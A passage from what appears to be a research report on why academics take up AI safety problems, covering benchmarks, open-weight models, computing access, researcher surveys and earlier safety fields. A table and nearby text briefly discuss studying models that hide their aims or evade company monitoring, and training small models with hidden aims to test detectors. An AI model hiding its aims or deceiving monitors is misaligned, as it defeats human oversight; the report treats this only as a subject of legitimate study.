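The 13% rise among returning senior authors and the fall in old keywords could both be due to chance. A typical paper in the study attracted about 12 new senior authors and 4 returning ones a year, so the percentage increases would add between four and five new authors and about half a returning one each year.

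A "new" author is anyone who had not cited that particular mouse before, even someone who had been a mouse geneticist for decades. Some newcomers may have switched from one of the comparison mice. This would hardly distort the estimates, because the comparison mice's loss would be spread over about 16 times as many papers, but it would mean that the agreements partly moved geneticists from one mouse to another.

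The evidence that better access increased use is also stronger than the evidence that it favoured newcomers. In *Économie de la science* (2016), a set of lecture slides, Aghion reports a test that allows for a separate citation trend for the affected mice before the agreements. In this test, the estimated immediate rise in citations falls to about 15%, followed by roughly 5% more each year. The yearly gain is nearly the same for new authors (5.2%) and returning ones (4.6%).

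The 2016 journal version of the mouse study found no fall in the creation of new engineered mice after access was opened up. This is evidence against the objection that nobody will make new tools unless they can restrict access to them. The result may not apply to advanced AI models, which cost far more to make and whose owners expect to earn money from them.

### Do new methods create new fields?

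The philosopher and economist Alexander Krauss makes a much broader claim in the title of a 2025 article, *New scientific fields are triggered by powerful new methods*. The idea goes back at least to the 1960s, when, according to *Scientific tools and Innovation* (2026), the historian of science Derek de Solla Price argued that new laboratory tools often come before new theories and shape them.

An earlier study, *Redefining the scientific method* (Krauss, 2024), looked at Nobel Prize and other major discoveries. It found that about a quarter of those made since 1900 lacked at least one element of the textbook scientific method (observation, experiment or hypothesis testing). But all of the major discoveries had required sophisticated methods or instruments, such as statistics, X-ray techniques or particle accelerators.

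This shows that tools are often necessary, but not that a new tool is enough to start a field. Suppose scientists invent 100 instruments and five of them lead to new fields. A historian who studied only those fields would find a new instrument behind every one and would miss the 95 that didn't lead to a field. Even when an instrument came before a field, it may not have created the interest in it, because scientists often build instruments to study problems they already care about. The Kinect study is more convincing on this point because Microsoft built the sensor for gamers.

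Krauss, Rosenfeld and Bornmann (2026), in *The Rising Dominance of Methods Across Science*, classified more than 3 million articles and found that the share whose main contribution was a method rose from about 20% in 1980 to 40% in 2019. Growth accelerated around 1990, as computers became cheap enough for most laboratories. The timing fits the idea that computing made methods easier to develop, but the study has no comparison group to confirm this.

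### How a benchmark makes a concern publishable

A benchmark, a fixed set of test items with a rule for scoring the answers, can turn a researcher's worry that chatbots mislead people into a project. Somebody writes several hundred questions designed to elicit common falsehoods from a model, decides what counts as a truthful answer, and publishes the scores of some existing models. A doctoral student can then propose a training method, run the same test and report whether the score improves. Reviewers can judge the result without first agreeing on what honesty means for a machine.

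Machine learning researchers have tested their methods on shared datasets for decades. The textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021) traces the practice to the late 1980s, when David Aha, a graduate student, created a public repository of datasets at the University of California, Irvine. Researchers had long held back some of their own data for testing, but the repository let many groups test on the same data. An annual image-recognition contest, held from 2010 to 2017, showed the whole field how successful deep learning was. The textbook credits benchmarks with helping researchers form communities as well as compare results.

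A benchmark therefore makes a topic easier to enter, and researchers can expect more recognition because the work will be easier to publish. It could also help with the coordination problem, since it gives the first entrants a common task and a reason to cite each other. Nobody seems to have measured how many researchers a safety benchmark attracts. An analyst could compare safety problems that gained a benchmark in a given year with similar ones that did not, although people may write benchmarks for problems that are already becoming popular.

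### What benchmarks leave out

Once a test becomes standard, researchers can focus on the test more than on the concern behind it. *The Benchmark Lottery* (2021) describes how researchers adopt accepted benchmarks, often without questioning their assumptions, and gradually tie new methods to them. The sociologists Bernard Koch and David Peterson, quoted in *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (2025), argue that when high-status publications require record scores, "the safest research choice becomes incrementally advancing proven methods". They partly blame this incentive for the rapid disappearance of several older approaches to AI after about 2014. Those approaches may also have faded because deep learning worked better.

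People outside a field can determine which tests it uses. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025) reports that machine-learning research has become concentrated on a small number of datasets from a few powerful institutions, and that researchers have borrowed many of these datasets from other tasks.

The largest review of safety benchmarks, *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann and colleagues, 2026), suggests that they cover familiar risks far better than unfamiliar ones. It examined 210 benchmarks, using a broad definition of safety that includes bias and offensive language.

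| Kind of risk | Benchmarks |
|---|---|
| Known risks, tested with predefined items | 170 |
| Known risks whose new forms the benchmark searches for | 33 |
| Problems documented elsewhere in machine learning but rarely treated as safety risks | 5 |
| Risks nobody had anticipated | 2 |

This imbalance is partly unavoidable, because nobody can write a test item for a danger they have not thought of. But it means newcomers have many more ready-made projects on recognised failures than on finding new ones.

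Most of the benchmarks, 166 of the 210, mainly count passes and failures. Only 36 distinguish between more and less severe harms, and 14 of those give a principled reason for the distinction. Yu and colleagues show how much a raw score can hide. They propose multiplying the share of harmful requests that a model answers by how often real users make such requests:

estimated frequency = (1 − refusal rate) × how common the request is.

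Claude 3 Haiku, an older model, refused 97.8% of test requests about self-harm and 95.1% of those involving hate or toxic language. In a large collection of real conversations, requests involving hate or toxic language were nearly three times as common as those about self-harm. Combining the refusal rates with these frequencies gives about 11 answered requests per million for self-harm and 69 per million for hate or toxic language. These figures don't account for how much harm each answer does, and a single self-harm answer could easily matter more than several insults.

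Some safety benchmarks may not measure safety separately from general ability. According to *Safety Benchmarks as Measurement Instruments* (2026), Ren and colleagues found that scores on many safety benchmarks rise closely with a model's general ability. A team could then raise its "safety" score by making the model more capable, which most machine learning research was already trying to do. This makes it easy to relabel ordinary capabilities work as safety research.

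Weak statistics add to the difficulty. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) describes a review by Bean and colleagues of 445 articles that introduced or used AI benchmarks. Only 16% of the articles used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. It can also be unclear what a benchmark measures. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) gathered results from 53 models on 56 benchmarks, 39 of them about safety. The documentation was so vague or inconsistent that the researchers had to decide for themselves what many of the benchmarks were meant to measure.

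Safety benchmarks also go out of date quickly, as *Between Rigor and Reality* (2026) notes. Models may see the test items during training, or improve until nearly every model gets full marks. Academics can usually publish a paper on a new benchmark but get much less credit for maintaining one, so a funder that wants people to keep working on a problem may need to pay for the benchmark's upkeep.

### Models that researchers can download

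The AI model is the essential equipment for most AI safety research. Academic researchers can send text to a commercial model over the internet and read its replies, but they usually can't see the calculations in between. The company may also change or withdraw the model before anyone has repeated the experiment. With an open-weight model, researchers can examine the internal calculations, alter the trained parameters and keep an exact copy.

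A model with open weights may still be closed in other respects. *Selecting Language Models for Social Science* (2026) distinguishes open weights from open source, which would also let people study how developers built the system. A researcher who wants to know which training documents caused a model's unwanted behavior also needs the training data, which many developers don't release.

The closest thing to a before-and-after study of an open release is *Open Sourcing GPTs* (Habibi, 2025), which examines LLaMA, a language model from Meta. Meta gave the weights to approved researchers in February 2023, and the weights leaked to the public about a week later. The paper combines publication records with activity on GitHub, the main website for sharing code, and finds a significant increase in research-related activity among people who studied language models.

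Habibi concludes that the release led to this increase. But ChatGPT had appeared only three months before LLaMA, and OpenAI released the much more capable GPT-4 three weeks after it. People already studying language models therefore had other reasons to become busier that spring. The study also measures how active these researchers were rather than how many people entered the field, and it does not separate safety research from other research.

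A stronger design would compare subjects that need different levels of access to models. Interpretability requires a model's internals, while many tests of chatbots' behaviour need only their replies. If open weights caused uptake, interpretability should have grown faster than behavioural testing after each major release of open weights, particularly at universities that had no partnership with an AI company. Researchers would have to check that the two subjects had been growing at similar rates beforehand.

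Companies tend to keep their best models closed. Habibi found that a model scoring 10 points higher than the best existing open model, on a 100-point test, was 10 to 11 percentage points less likely to be released openly. Big technology companies were more willing than other businesses to release models. Habibi attributes this to their owning many products that could benefit from outside improvements, whereas a smaller company depends more on selling access. Academics therefore get the most freedom with models somewhat behind the leading ones.

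### Shared software and computing

Researchers need software as well as open weights to experiment easily on a model. Shared interpretability software makes these experiments easier, somewhat as Kinect did for motion-sensing research. TransformerLens, a free library started by the interpretability researcher Neel Nanda, lets people record and change a language model's internal activity with a few lines of code. Without such a library, a newcomer might spend weeks adapting code to each new model.

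Some developers also share results that took a lot of computing power to produce. In 2024 Google DeepMind released Gemma Scope, a collection of more than 400 sparse autoencoders, which are tools that break a model's internal activity into parts people may be able to interpret. Making them took about 15% as much computing as training one of the models they were made for, which has 9 billion parameters. A student can now download them and start on a scientific question without having to train them first.

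The largest open-weight models still need more hardware than most laboratories own. The National Deep Inference Fabric, which Northeastern University leads with $9 million from NSF, runs such models on shared computers. Researchers write an experiment on an ordinary laptop using software called NNsight, send it to the service and get back the measurements they asked for. The service can run many experiments on the same model at once.

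The UK AI Security Institute publishes Inspect, a free framework for testing models, with a large collection of ready-made evaluations. Researchers can reuse its code to run tests and record the answers, and concentrate on designing the questions.

The number of downloads or user accounts would be a poor measure of whether these tools bring new researchers to a problem. An established interpretability group's automated systems may download a library hundreds of times, while a newcomer who goes on to change career may download it once. Linking users to their publication records would be more informative, since it would show how many had published on the subject before. It still would not show whether the tool caused newcomers to enter, because people who had already decided to enter would be the most likely to look for it. A service with more applicants than places could test this by allocating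 some places by lottery and comparing the later work of winners and losers.

### The computing gap

Universities have far less computing power than the companies whose models they study. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, 2025) estimated that companies' share of the total performance of AI supercomputers in its dataset rose from 40% in 2019 to 80% in 2025. The largest system in the dataset had 200,000 AI chips. According to Stanford HAI's 2025 AI Index, industry produced nearly 90% of the notable AI models released in 2024.

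The gap is widest for training. According to Habibi, the initial training of a leading language model takes thousands of chips running for months and cost tens of millions of dollars as of 2023. Adapting a finished model to a particular purpose costs a small fraction as much and may need only 10,000 to 100,000 examples. Universities can skip the initial training by starting from open-weight models.

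Academics can also train small models from scratch. Pythia-1B, a model with a billion parameters, took its developers three days to train on 64 chips. In *$100K or 100 Days* (2024), Khandelwal and colleagues reproduced the training conditions and found that four chips could train the model in 18 days. Newer techniques that used the hardware more efficiently reduced the total from 192 chip-days to 72. A department could do this once, but a project that needed 20 versions of the model would occupy the same four chips for almost a year.

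How much this limits safety research depends on the question. The table below is a rough guide.

| Question | What researchers usually need |
|---|---|
| Can an interpretability method find a mechanism that researchers built into a model? | A small model they train themselves |
| What does safety training change inside a model? | An open-weight model of moderate size |
| Does a problem get worse as models grow? | A series of similar models of different sizes |
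| Can a model hide its aims throughout a long and difficult task? | One of the most capable models, preferably with its internals |
| Would a company's monitoring catch a misbehaving model? | The company's own systems |

Small models are often better for developing methods, because researchers can repeat an experiment many times and sometimes know the right answer in advance. For example, they can train a small model to have a hidden aim and check whether a detection method finds it. But a trained-in aim may be easier to detect than one that arose by accident. A small model may also show no sign of deception only because it is too weak to deceive anyone, so the result is weak evidence of how a stronger model would behave.

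Studying a series of models of increasing size helps researchers predict how larger models will behave if the trend is smooth. If a failure becomes steadily more common from 1 billion to 70 billion parameters, they have some reason to expect more of it in larger models. But they can't predict an ability from results on smaller models if it appears only above a certain size.

Differences in access probably influence which safety problems academics choose. Interpretability is the largest AI safety subject at the main conferences, and academics can do much of it on models they can download. Scheming and deception are harder to study convincingly without very capable models. But interpretability also fits conference review better and was already popular, so access is only one likely reason academics study it more. More computing power alone would do little for agent foundations, which is short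 of well-defined questions.

### Access from companies, and legal protection

AI companies give some academics free use of their commercial models. OpenAI's Researcher Access Program has offered up to $1,000 of credit per project, and Anthropic has a similar programme for safety research. Such credit can pay to test how a model answers several thousand questions. It does not usually come with access to the model's internals or training data, and it is much smaller than the £450,000 average grant in the first round of the Alignment Project. These programmes are therefore more likely to help academics try out a safety question than move into the field.

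Companies also choose who gets access to their models. A researcher who depends on a company for access may hesitate to study something that would embarrass it, even if nobody at the company objects. A programme run by a public body or a university consortium could reduce that pressure by selecting projects itself, with companies supplying the models under fixed terms.

Outside testers also face a legal problem, because testing whether a model will behave dangerously can mean asking it for things its terms of service prohibit. The company may respond by closing the account. In March 2024 more than 350 researchers and other supporters signed an open letter asking AI companies for a "safe harbour", a promise not to sue or suspend people who do safety research in good faith and follow rules for disclosing what they find. The proposal, by Shayne Longpre and colleagues, also called for independent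 review of who qualifies, so that a company could not exclude its critics.

Researchers asked for an exemption from a US copyright rule against bypassing digital locks so they could test generative AI systems for bias and other problems. The Copyright Office declined to recommend the exemption in October 2024, largely because the obstacles researchers described came from companies' terms of service and control of their platforms. An exemption would not have stopped a company from closing a researcher's account.

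The mouse study is the best available evidence on what legal protection might do. The Jackson Laboratory had supplied Onco mice without DuPont's consent since the early 1990s, so scientists could get them but risked a lawsuit by using them. The 1999 agreement mainly removed that risk, and citations to papers on Onco mice then rose by 27% relative to the comparison group. Citations rose by 47% for Cre-lox mice, which, unlike Onco mice, had also been hard to obtain. But the study included only 28 Cre-lox papers, so the difference between the two increases could easily be chance.

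Removing a legal threat can increase research even when researchers can already get the material. The evidence for this comes from biomedicine, so applying it to AI is an inference, and the threats differ. Mouse geneticists feared a legal claim on their future discoveries, while AI researchers are more likely to fear losing an account halfway through a project. A doctoral student with one year of funding left may choose another topic because of that risk.

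### How AI tools affect topic choice

AI has also become a research tool, which may change which problems scientists choose. In January 2026 James Evans and colleagues published a study in *Nature* of 41 million papers, using a language model to identify those whose authors had used AI in their research. Musser (2026) reports in *Risky Business* that scientists who used AI published more than three times as many papers as those who did not and advanced faster in their careers. But research that used AI favoured established areas over new ones. Evans and colleagues estimated that AI use was associated with a nearly 5% fall in the range of topics that scientists collectively studied and a 22% fall in how much they engaged with one another's work.

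These are correlations. Ambitious scientists with large teams may be quicker to adopt AI and would have published more in any case. The data also go back to 1980 and include older kinds of machine learning, so they do not isolate the effect of recent systems that can write code or suggest hypotheses.

A likely reason for the narrowing is that AI has been most useful where data are plentiful, and new problems have little data. The narrowing is compatible with the Kinect study, in which people covered more topics after getting a new tool, because that study measured each person's range of topics rather than the whole field's. Suppose ten scientists each study a different topic, and a new tool leads them all to study the same two topics instead. Each scientist now covers twice as many topics, but the field covers only two instead of ten.

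This narrowing may affect AI safety less than other new problems, because researchers can generate data by running the models they study. AI systems that write code could also make it much easier for an economist or a psychologist to run technical experiments. They would help most with work that a computer can score automatically, such as improving a benchmark result. If so, AI tools would draw newcomers mainly towards safety problems that already have good tests.

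## Does believing that a problem is important lead researchers to work on it?

Most AI researchers say that AI safety deserves a higher priority, but few of their papers are about it. In the decision rule, believing that a problem is important adds to a researcher's interest (I). Surveys show roughly how common this belief is. There is much less evidence on whether it changes anyone's research, and most of that evidence comes from one set of interviews.

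### What AI researchers say

*AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reports that more than half of the AI researchers in a survey favoured slowing or stopping development of the most advanced AI. But a slowdown would mostly constrain a few companies, so a specialist in computer vision could support it without changing topic. Researchers closer to the most advanced systems disagree about the danger. *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) reports interviews with 25 leading researchers from companies and universities, who were divided on how risky it would be to let AI systems do AI research.

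The largest recent survey, *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026), asked about worries in general. The team emailed 99,516 people who had written AI preprints in June 2024 and analysed 4,260 replies, 77% of them from people at universities or research organisations. The response rate was 7.6% counting everyone who started the survey, but the replies analysed came from 4.3% of those invited. One question was "What one thing most worries you about AI?", and researchers sorted the 3,718 written answers into categories.

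| Main worry | Share of answers |
|---|---|
| Malicious use | 10.6% |
| Misuse | 9.9% |
| Misinformation | 8.8% |
| Effects on jobs | 7.1% |
| Hype | 5.1% |
| Bias | 4.5% |
| Alignment and control | 4.0% |
| AI as a "black box" | 3.8% |
| Existential risk | 3.4% |

Responsible AI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, a summary by the same team, answers its title question with "our survey suggests not". The survey question can't support that conclusion because it recorded only each respondent's greatest worry. Someone who worries most about misinformation may also worry a great deal about extinction, and a danger that every respondent ranked second would score zero.

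The low figure for existential risk also understates concern about the problems that AI safety researchers study. Red-teaming and safeguards, two of the larger safety subjects at the main conferences, deal partly with malicious use, and interpretability deals with the worry that AI models are black boxes. Malicious use, black-box models, alignment and existential risk together account for at most 22% of answers. The share may be lower because some answers fell into more than one category.

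Researchers sound more worried when asked directly about extinction. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), by Grace, Sandkühler and Stewart with six colleagues, reports an autumn 2023 survey of 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI venues. Depending on the question's wording, between 38% and 51% gave at least a 10% chance to outcomes as bad as human extinction. Most (70%) said AI safety research should have more priority than it had then, but 55% thought people's concerns about future AI risks were due largely or almost entirely to misunderstandings of AI research.

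That survey used the term "safety research" broadly. One version of the question defined it as work aimed mainly at minimising the risks of AI, beyond what better capabilities would achieve anyway. The examples included research on long-term existential risks, formal verification, and policy research on how to maximise AI's public benefits. A respondent could want more of this policy research without caring about alignment.

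Only about 15% of the people invited to the survey took part. A commenter on Grace (2024), *Survey of 2,778 AI authors*, a summary posted on a forum, objected that researchers who are unconcerned about AI risk may not have opened the survey. Grace replies in *FAQ* that critics underestimate the survey's methods, partly because earlier descriptions of them were too brief. Still, if people who did not respond were half as likely as respondents to want more safety research, the share among everyone invited would be about 40%, compared with 70% among respondents.

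### How opinion compares with the research

An earlier survey, *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Zhang et al., 2021), surveyed 524 researchers in 2019 and asked how much AI safety should be prioritised "relative to today", on a five-point scale from "much less" to "much more". In 2016, 352 researchers answered a similar question in the first survey by AI Impacts, which Grace leads. The last column below comes from the LessWrong count of papers at the main machine-learning conferences, which begins in 2019.

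| Year of survey | Wanted AI safety to have more priority | Safety's share of conference papers |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 47% | Not counted |
| 2019 | 68% | 0.3% |
| 2023 | 70% | 1.5% |

Zhang and colleagues warn that different definitions of safety may explain some of the rise after 2016. Between 2019 and 2023, safety's share of papers grew fivefold, while the share of researchers who wanted safety to get more priority hardly changed. That share also hardly changed between the 2022 and 2023 AI Impacts surveys, even though ChatGPT came out between them. Growing agreement that safety deserves more priority therefore doesn't seem to explain the growth in papers, at least up to 2023.

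However, the question asks about change from the current level, and that level was rising. Someone who thought safety should make up 1% of AI research would have answered "more" in 2019 and "less" in 2023. The share answering "more" could therefore have stayed at 70% even if people came to want more safety research. AI Impacts surveyed another 1,580 researchers in 2024, and its *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* describes their view of advanced AI as "uncertain, unsafe, and sooner than we thought".

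Most of the gap between 70% of researchers and 1.5% of papers could arise without hypocrisy. If everyone in the 70% had wanted safety to grow to 5% of papers, only about one paper in 29 would have had to change topic, so nearly all of these researchers could have kept their old topics without contradicting themselves. Many may also see good reasons to continue with ordinary AI research. In a survey of 2,352 AI scientists that O'Donovan and colleagues summarise, the largest group, 41%, thought AI had both high risks and high benefits.

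Agreeing that a danger matters takes no effort. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that 70% of 1,001 American voters polled in 2023 agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. Few of them could have done anything about that risk in their jobs.

### Why concerned researchers stay with their topics

The best evidence on researchers' own reasons comes from interviews that Vael Gates, then a postdoctoral fellow at Stanford, held with 97 AI researchers in February and March 2022. *Predicting research interest in AI alignment* describes the interviews, which lasted 40 to 60 minutes each. Almost all of the researchers had submitted papers to NeurIPS or ICML in 2021. About two-thirds worked only in academia, and 38 were doctoral students.

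Gates presented interviewees with the argument that highly intelligent systems will fail to do exactly what their designers intended, and that this is dangerous. More than half (55) called the argument valid at some point in the conversation, including 30 who had never heard of AI alignment. But when Gates asked 55 of the interviewees, chosen partly by how the conversation was going, whether they might work on alignment, only 13 (24%) were potentially interested. The share among all interviewees is probably lower, because Gates was less likely to ask people who had rejected the arguments. If none of those who weren't asked would have been interested, it would be 13%.

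Almost all of the 13 said they would first need more knowledge, a more specific research question, or some incentive to work on it. This fits the evidence on switching costs and helps explain why the UK AI Security Institute sorted its alignment questions by discipline.

Some of the people who were not interested said the problem was not theirs to address because they had other priorities, interests or skills. Others wanted to see examples of the danger in existing systems. Some felt they were too far from the forefront of AI to contribute, which is understandable for a doctoral student at a university with little computing power.

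Many interviewees also assumed that AI companies, governments or society would keep things under control. If each researcher who accepts the argument expects someone better placed to act on it, very little research can result even when many are concerned. Telling these researchers how few people work on the problem may persuade more of them to take it up than repeating why it is dangerous.

Lack of knowledge could also keep concern low. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) reports that many AI experts have had little exposure to the main ideas of AI safety, and that those least familiar with them are the least concerned. Teaching researchers about safety might therefore make them more concerned, but low concern could also explain the unfamiliarity, because people who think the danger is remote have little reason to read about it. In Gates's interviews, people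 who had heard of alignment were only slightly more likely to accept the argument than people who had not.

### Attempts to persuade researchers

Gates contacted the interviewees again five to six months later, and 95% responded. About half (51%) said the interview had had a lasting effect on their beliefs, and 15% (about 14 people) said it had led them to do something new at work. This could be as small as reading a paper or as large as starting a project, so the 15% figure does not measure how many took up the problem.

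These numbers are encouraging for a conversation of under an hour, but there was no comparison group. The follow-up took place before ChatGPT appeared, so ChatGPT can't explain the changes, though other advances in AI that year might. Some interviewees may also have wanted to please an interviewer who plainly cared about the subject. Gates's invitations did not mention AI safety, which should have helped to attract people who didn't already care about it. But Gates says that very few people replied and that this biased the sample towards friendly people. One person also sorted most of the answers into categories, without blinding.

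A study that counted safety papers instead of measuring opinions would need far more people. Suppose that 8% of researchers would write a safety paper within three years without an interview, and 12% would with one. To have an 80% chance of detecting that difference, the study would need about 880 people in each of two randomly assigned groups. Interviewing each person in one group for 50 minutes would take more than 700 hours. This would cost little compared with most AI safety grant programmes, but nobody seems to have tried it.

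It is also hard to tell in advance whom a conversation will influence. In *Predicting research interest in AI alignment*, Gates looked for characteristics that could predict this, but called the process messy and gave up on releasing the full workings. Researchers in reinforcement learning, robotics and interpretability accepted the alignment argument more often than those in computer vision or language processing, though some of these groups had only a handful of people.

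Written arguments can reach more researchers than interviews can. In a pilot study, Gates and Collin Burns asked 28 randomly selected authors from the 2021 ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS conferences to rate how much they liked and agreed with introductory texts on AI safety. The respondents preferred technical texts that machine-learning researchers had written for their colleagues over philosophical ones.

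With 28 readers, a result of 50% has a margin of error of about 19 percentage points either way, so the study can't reliably rank texts with similar ratings. It also can't show why readers preferred the technical texts, which differed from the others in author, length and argument as well as style. A commenter on *What AI safety materials do ML researchers find compelling?* pointed out that the least popular essays were the most direct about existential risk. An essay could therefore win approval by leaving out the argument its author most wanted to make. The study did not follow the readers' later work.

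### Is importance what is missing?

Some people who want to recruit academics to AI safety think the main obstacle is the difficulty of judging whether safety research is any good, rather than a need to persuade academics that the problem matters. They argue that academics take up a problem when it is important, interesting, doable, publishable and fundable, and that AI safety has usually met the first two conditions. Without a benchmark that people generally trust, an expert has to read each paper and think hard about it, and there are few such experts. Becoming one could take a year or two and produce little publishable work.

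An invented example shows what this would mean for someone recruiting researchers to work on a problem. Suppose 70% of researchers think the problem is important, 20% have a question they could work on, 50% could publish the results and 50% could get funding. If these conditions are independent and a researcher needs all four, 3.5% will take up the problem. Convincing every remaining sceptic would raise the figure to 5%, while doubling the number with a workable question would raise it to 7%.

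Specialists report a similar shortage of clear directions. *Expert Survey* (2025) asked 53 of them to rate 105 areas of research on AI reliability and security. It describes two bottlenecks: too few researchers with the necessary technical skills, and uncertainty about which areas would reduce risk most for a given effort. Without guidance, newcomers may follow the best-known laboratories. These opinions come from people already in the field, who might not notice if outsiders were staying away because they weren't convinced the problem was important.

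The conditions are also unlikely to be independent. Researchers who are convinced that a problem matters will look harder for a workable question and tolerate more rejections. This is the best reason to think that conviction matters most for the first few entrants. They can expect little recognition or money, so only unusually strong interest would make the move worthwhile. Later entrants need only a mild belief that the problem is important.

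Surveys of typical researchers can't test this, because a few dozen unusual people could be enough to start a field. Timing could also matter, because each new paper is a larger share of the total when a field is small. The main conferences accepted 48 AI safety papers in 2022. If three of the people Gates interviewed had each added one, the total would have grown by about 6%. Three more papers would have added only 0.3% to the 2026 total.

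### Academics who reject the framing

Some academics have considered the case for AI safety and disagree with it. O'Donovan and colleagues argue that the field has put speculative, long-term dangers ahead of current harms, which affect some people more than others. They want researchers and policymakers to work on the risks that already worry the public. They also think that "alignment" usually rests on a narrow idea of human values and AI design, and that a few powerful people have shaped the public debate.

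These critics tend to see AI as a "normal technology", a phrase they take from Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor. On this view, most harm comes from what people and institutions do with AI. One survey respondent dismissed the danger of a "super intelligent gone-rogue AI" and worried about people using much less intelligent systems for their own benefit. Others objected to the hype. Among researchers who did not think artificial general intelligence (AI that matches people at most intellectual work) was inevitable, 10% gave hype as their main worry, compared with 2% of those who did.

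Part of this disagreement is about what AI will be able to do. In another survey that O'Donovan and colleagues summarise, 76% of 475 AAAI members thought scaling up current methods was unlikely to produce artificial general intelligence. A researcher who believes that may reasonably regard work on controlling such systems as premature. AI systems have become much more capable since that survey, so fewer researchers may hold this view now.

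Better evidence about capabilities would not settle the rest of the disagreement, because two people could agree that advanced AI is coming soon and still differ on whether preventing a possible catastrophe should come before reducing discrimination today. O'Donovan and colleagues are also concerned about who sets research priorities, and most of their respondents thought the technology industry had too much influence over them. A funding call designed with AI companies could deter people who hold this view, however well it explained the danger.

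An academic who studies bias because it seems the most urgent problem is acting on a belief about importance, even though a narrow count of AI safety papers would exclude the work. Some critics of the usual arguments for AI safety could also have their own reasons to study problems that safety specialists care about, such as how chatbots manipulate people or how criminals misuse them. A count of safety papers might include that research, but it would not show that the researchers rejected those arguments.

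## What drew academics to earlier safety problems outside AI?

Scientists warned for about two decades that everyday chemicals might damage human genes before many researchers worked on the problem. The same was true of warnings that quantum computers might one day break encryption. Research on the safety of nanomaterials grew sooner after the first warnings, in a country whose government had planned for that research while building up nanotechnology. These three cases lack proper comparison groups, so they suggest what draws academics to a safety problem but can't prove it.

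### Genetic toxicology

Chemical mutagens alter genes, and the damage they do to egg or sperm cells can pass to later generations. Two scientists in Edinburgh discovered them in 1941 during wartime research on mustard gas. *Chemical Consequences* (Frickel 2004) traces how this discovery became a safety problem. In 1950 the geneticist Joshua Lederberg wrote to Hermann Muller, who had won a Nobel Prize for work on radiation and mutation, that chemical mutagens might be as serious a problem as the careless use of radiation. Both men raised the issue in print in 1955.

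Geneticists already used mutagens, but as tools for studying how genes work. Most who considered the danger assumed that only very poisonous chemicals could damage genes, or that the body would destroy the chemicals first. At a conference in Princeton in 1960, a pharmacologist argued that caffeine might be an important mutagen in people. A microbiologist replied that there had been "too much said today on too few facts".

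Appeals to institutions also failed. Alexander Hollaender, who directed biology at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee, could not develop the subject there because the Atomic Energy Commission was paying for research on radiation. He then approached universities, chemical companies and two scientific societies without success. In 1966 a panel of geneticists advising the NIH discussed the problem, but the agency's director twice declined to publish its report.

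The stall ended without a major scientific advance. Frickel judges that the central facts about chemical mutagens were essentially the same in 1968 as in 1960. Funding and politics had changed much more. The Atomic Energy Commission was encouraging its laboratories to diversify, and federal support for basic research fell by 10% in real terms between 1968 and 1971. Both changes gave radiation biologists a reason to look for other work. At Oak Ridge, externally funded projects outside nuclear science grew from almost nothing in 1961 to 14% of the laboratory's research in 1969. Rachel Carson's 1962 book *Silent Spring* had also made synthetic chemicals a public concern.

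Hollaender and others founded the Environmental Mutagen Society in early 1969. Its members helped set up a registry of chemical mutagens and ran training workshops with support from committees of the National Academy of Sciences. A new federal institute for environmental health opened a branch for mutation research in 1972. In 1976 Congress passed a law that made mutagenicity part of the testing of new chemicals, which created a market for the field's expertise.

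Research and organised activity both grew quickly.

| Measure | Earlier | Later |
|---|---|---|
| Entries for chemical mutagens in the yearly index of the journal *Mutation Research* | 35 (1968) | 361 (1972) |
| Entries for radiation in the same index | 45 (1968) | 84 (1972) |
| Members of the Environmental Mutagen Society | 87 (June 1969) | 452 (a year later) |
| Conferences, workshops, new organisations and similar events per year | Fewer than 2 (1964–68) | About 13 (1969–76) |

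The journal published two volumes in 1968 and three in 1972. Entries per volume rose nearly sevenfold for chemicals and by 24% for radiation, so growth in mutation research as a whole explains little of the rise in chemical entries. Some of that rise could be relabelling, because scientists who had long used chemicals as tools now had a reason to emphasise them.

The society cannot have started the growth in papers, which began in 1968, although Hollaender was already campaigning in 1967. The society may have helped sustain the growth, but rising public concern and the search for new funding could also have produced both the society and the papers.

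Academics were the largest group in the society by the end of 1969, with 119 of its 276 members, but government scientists held 13 of the 24 leading posts in 1970. All the academics among the leaders had tenure. Frickel infers that people take up such causes when their careers are secure, which is plausible, but scientific societies usually choose established people to lead them, so the leaders' seniority is weak evidence of who entered the field. People who had studied mutations caused by radiation could also switch to chemicals fairly easily, since they could use many of the same methods.

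### The safety of nanomaterials

Nanotechnology deals with materials about 1 to 100 billionths of a metre in size, which can behave differently from larger pieces of the same substance. Concern about their safety came largely from toxicologists who had spent the 1990s studying how very fine airborne particles affect the lungs. They could study engineered particles with much the same methods. *Two Decades of Nanotoxicology* (Gonçalves, Santos and colleagues, 2026) says the field was named nanotoxicology in a 2004 paper.

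The US government took an early interest in the questions these toxicologists studied, so they did not have to overcome two decades of official indifference. The National Nanotechnology Initiative (NNI), which coordinates research across federal agencies, included environmental and health questions in its original plan in 2000. In its history of this research, the NNI reports that representatives of NSF, the NIH and the Environmental Protection Agency championed dedicated safety studies early on. The initiative published a research strategy in 2008 and, after criticism from the National Academies, a revised one in 2011.

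Academics took up earlier safety problems mainly because funding was available. US federal spending on the environmental, health and safety effects of nanotechnology rose from $35 million in 2005 to about $100 million a year in 2014–2016, according to the National Nanotechnology Initiative. The total for 2005 to 2021 exceeded $1.3 billion. Some of this money paid for research centres led by Duke University and the University of California, Los Angeles, which gave academics a place to work on the subject as well as a grant.

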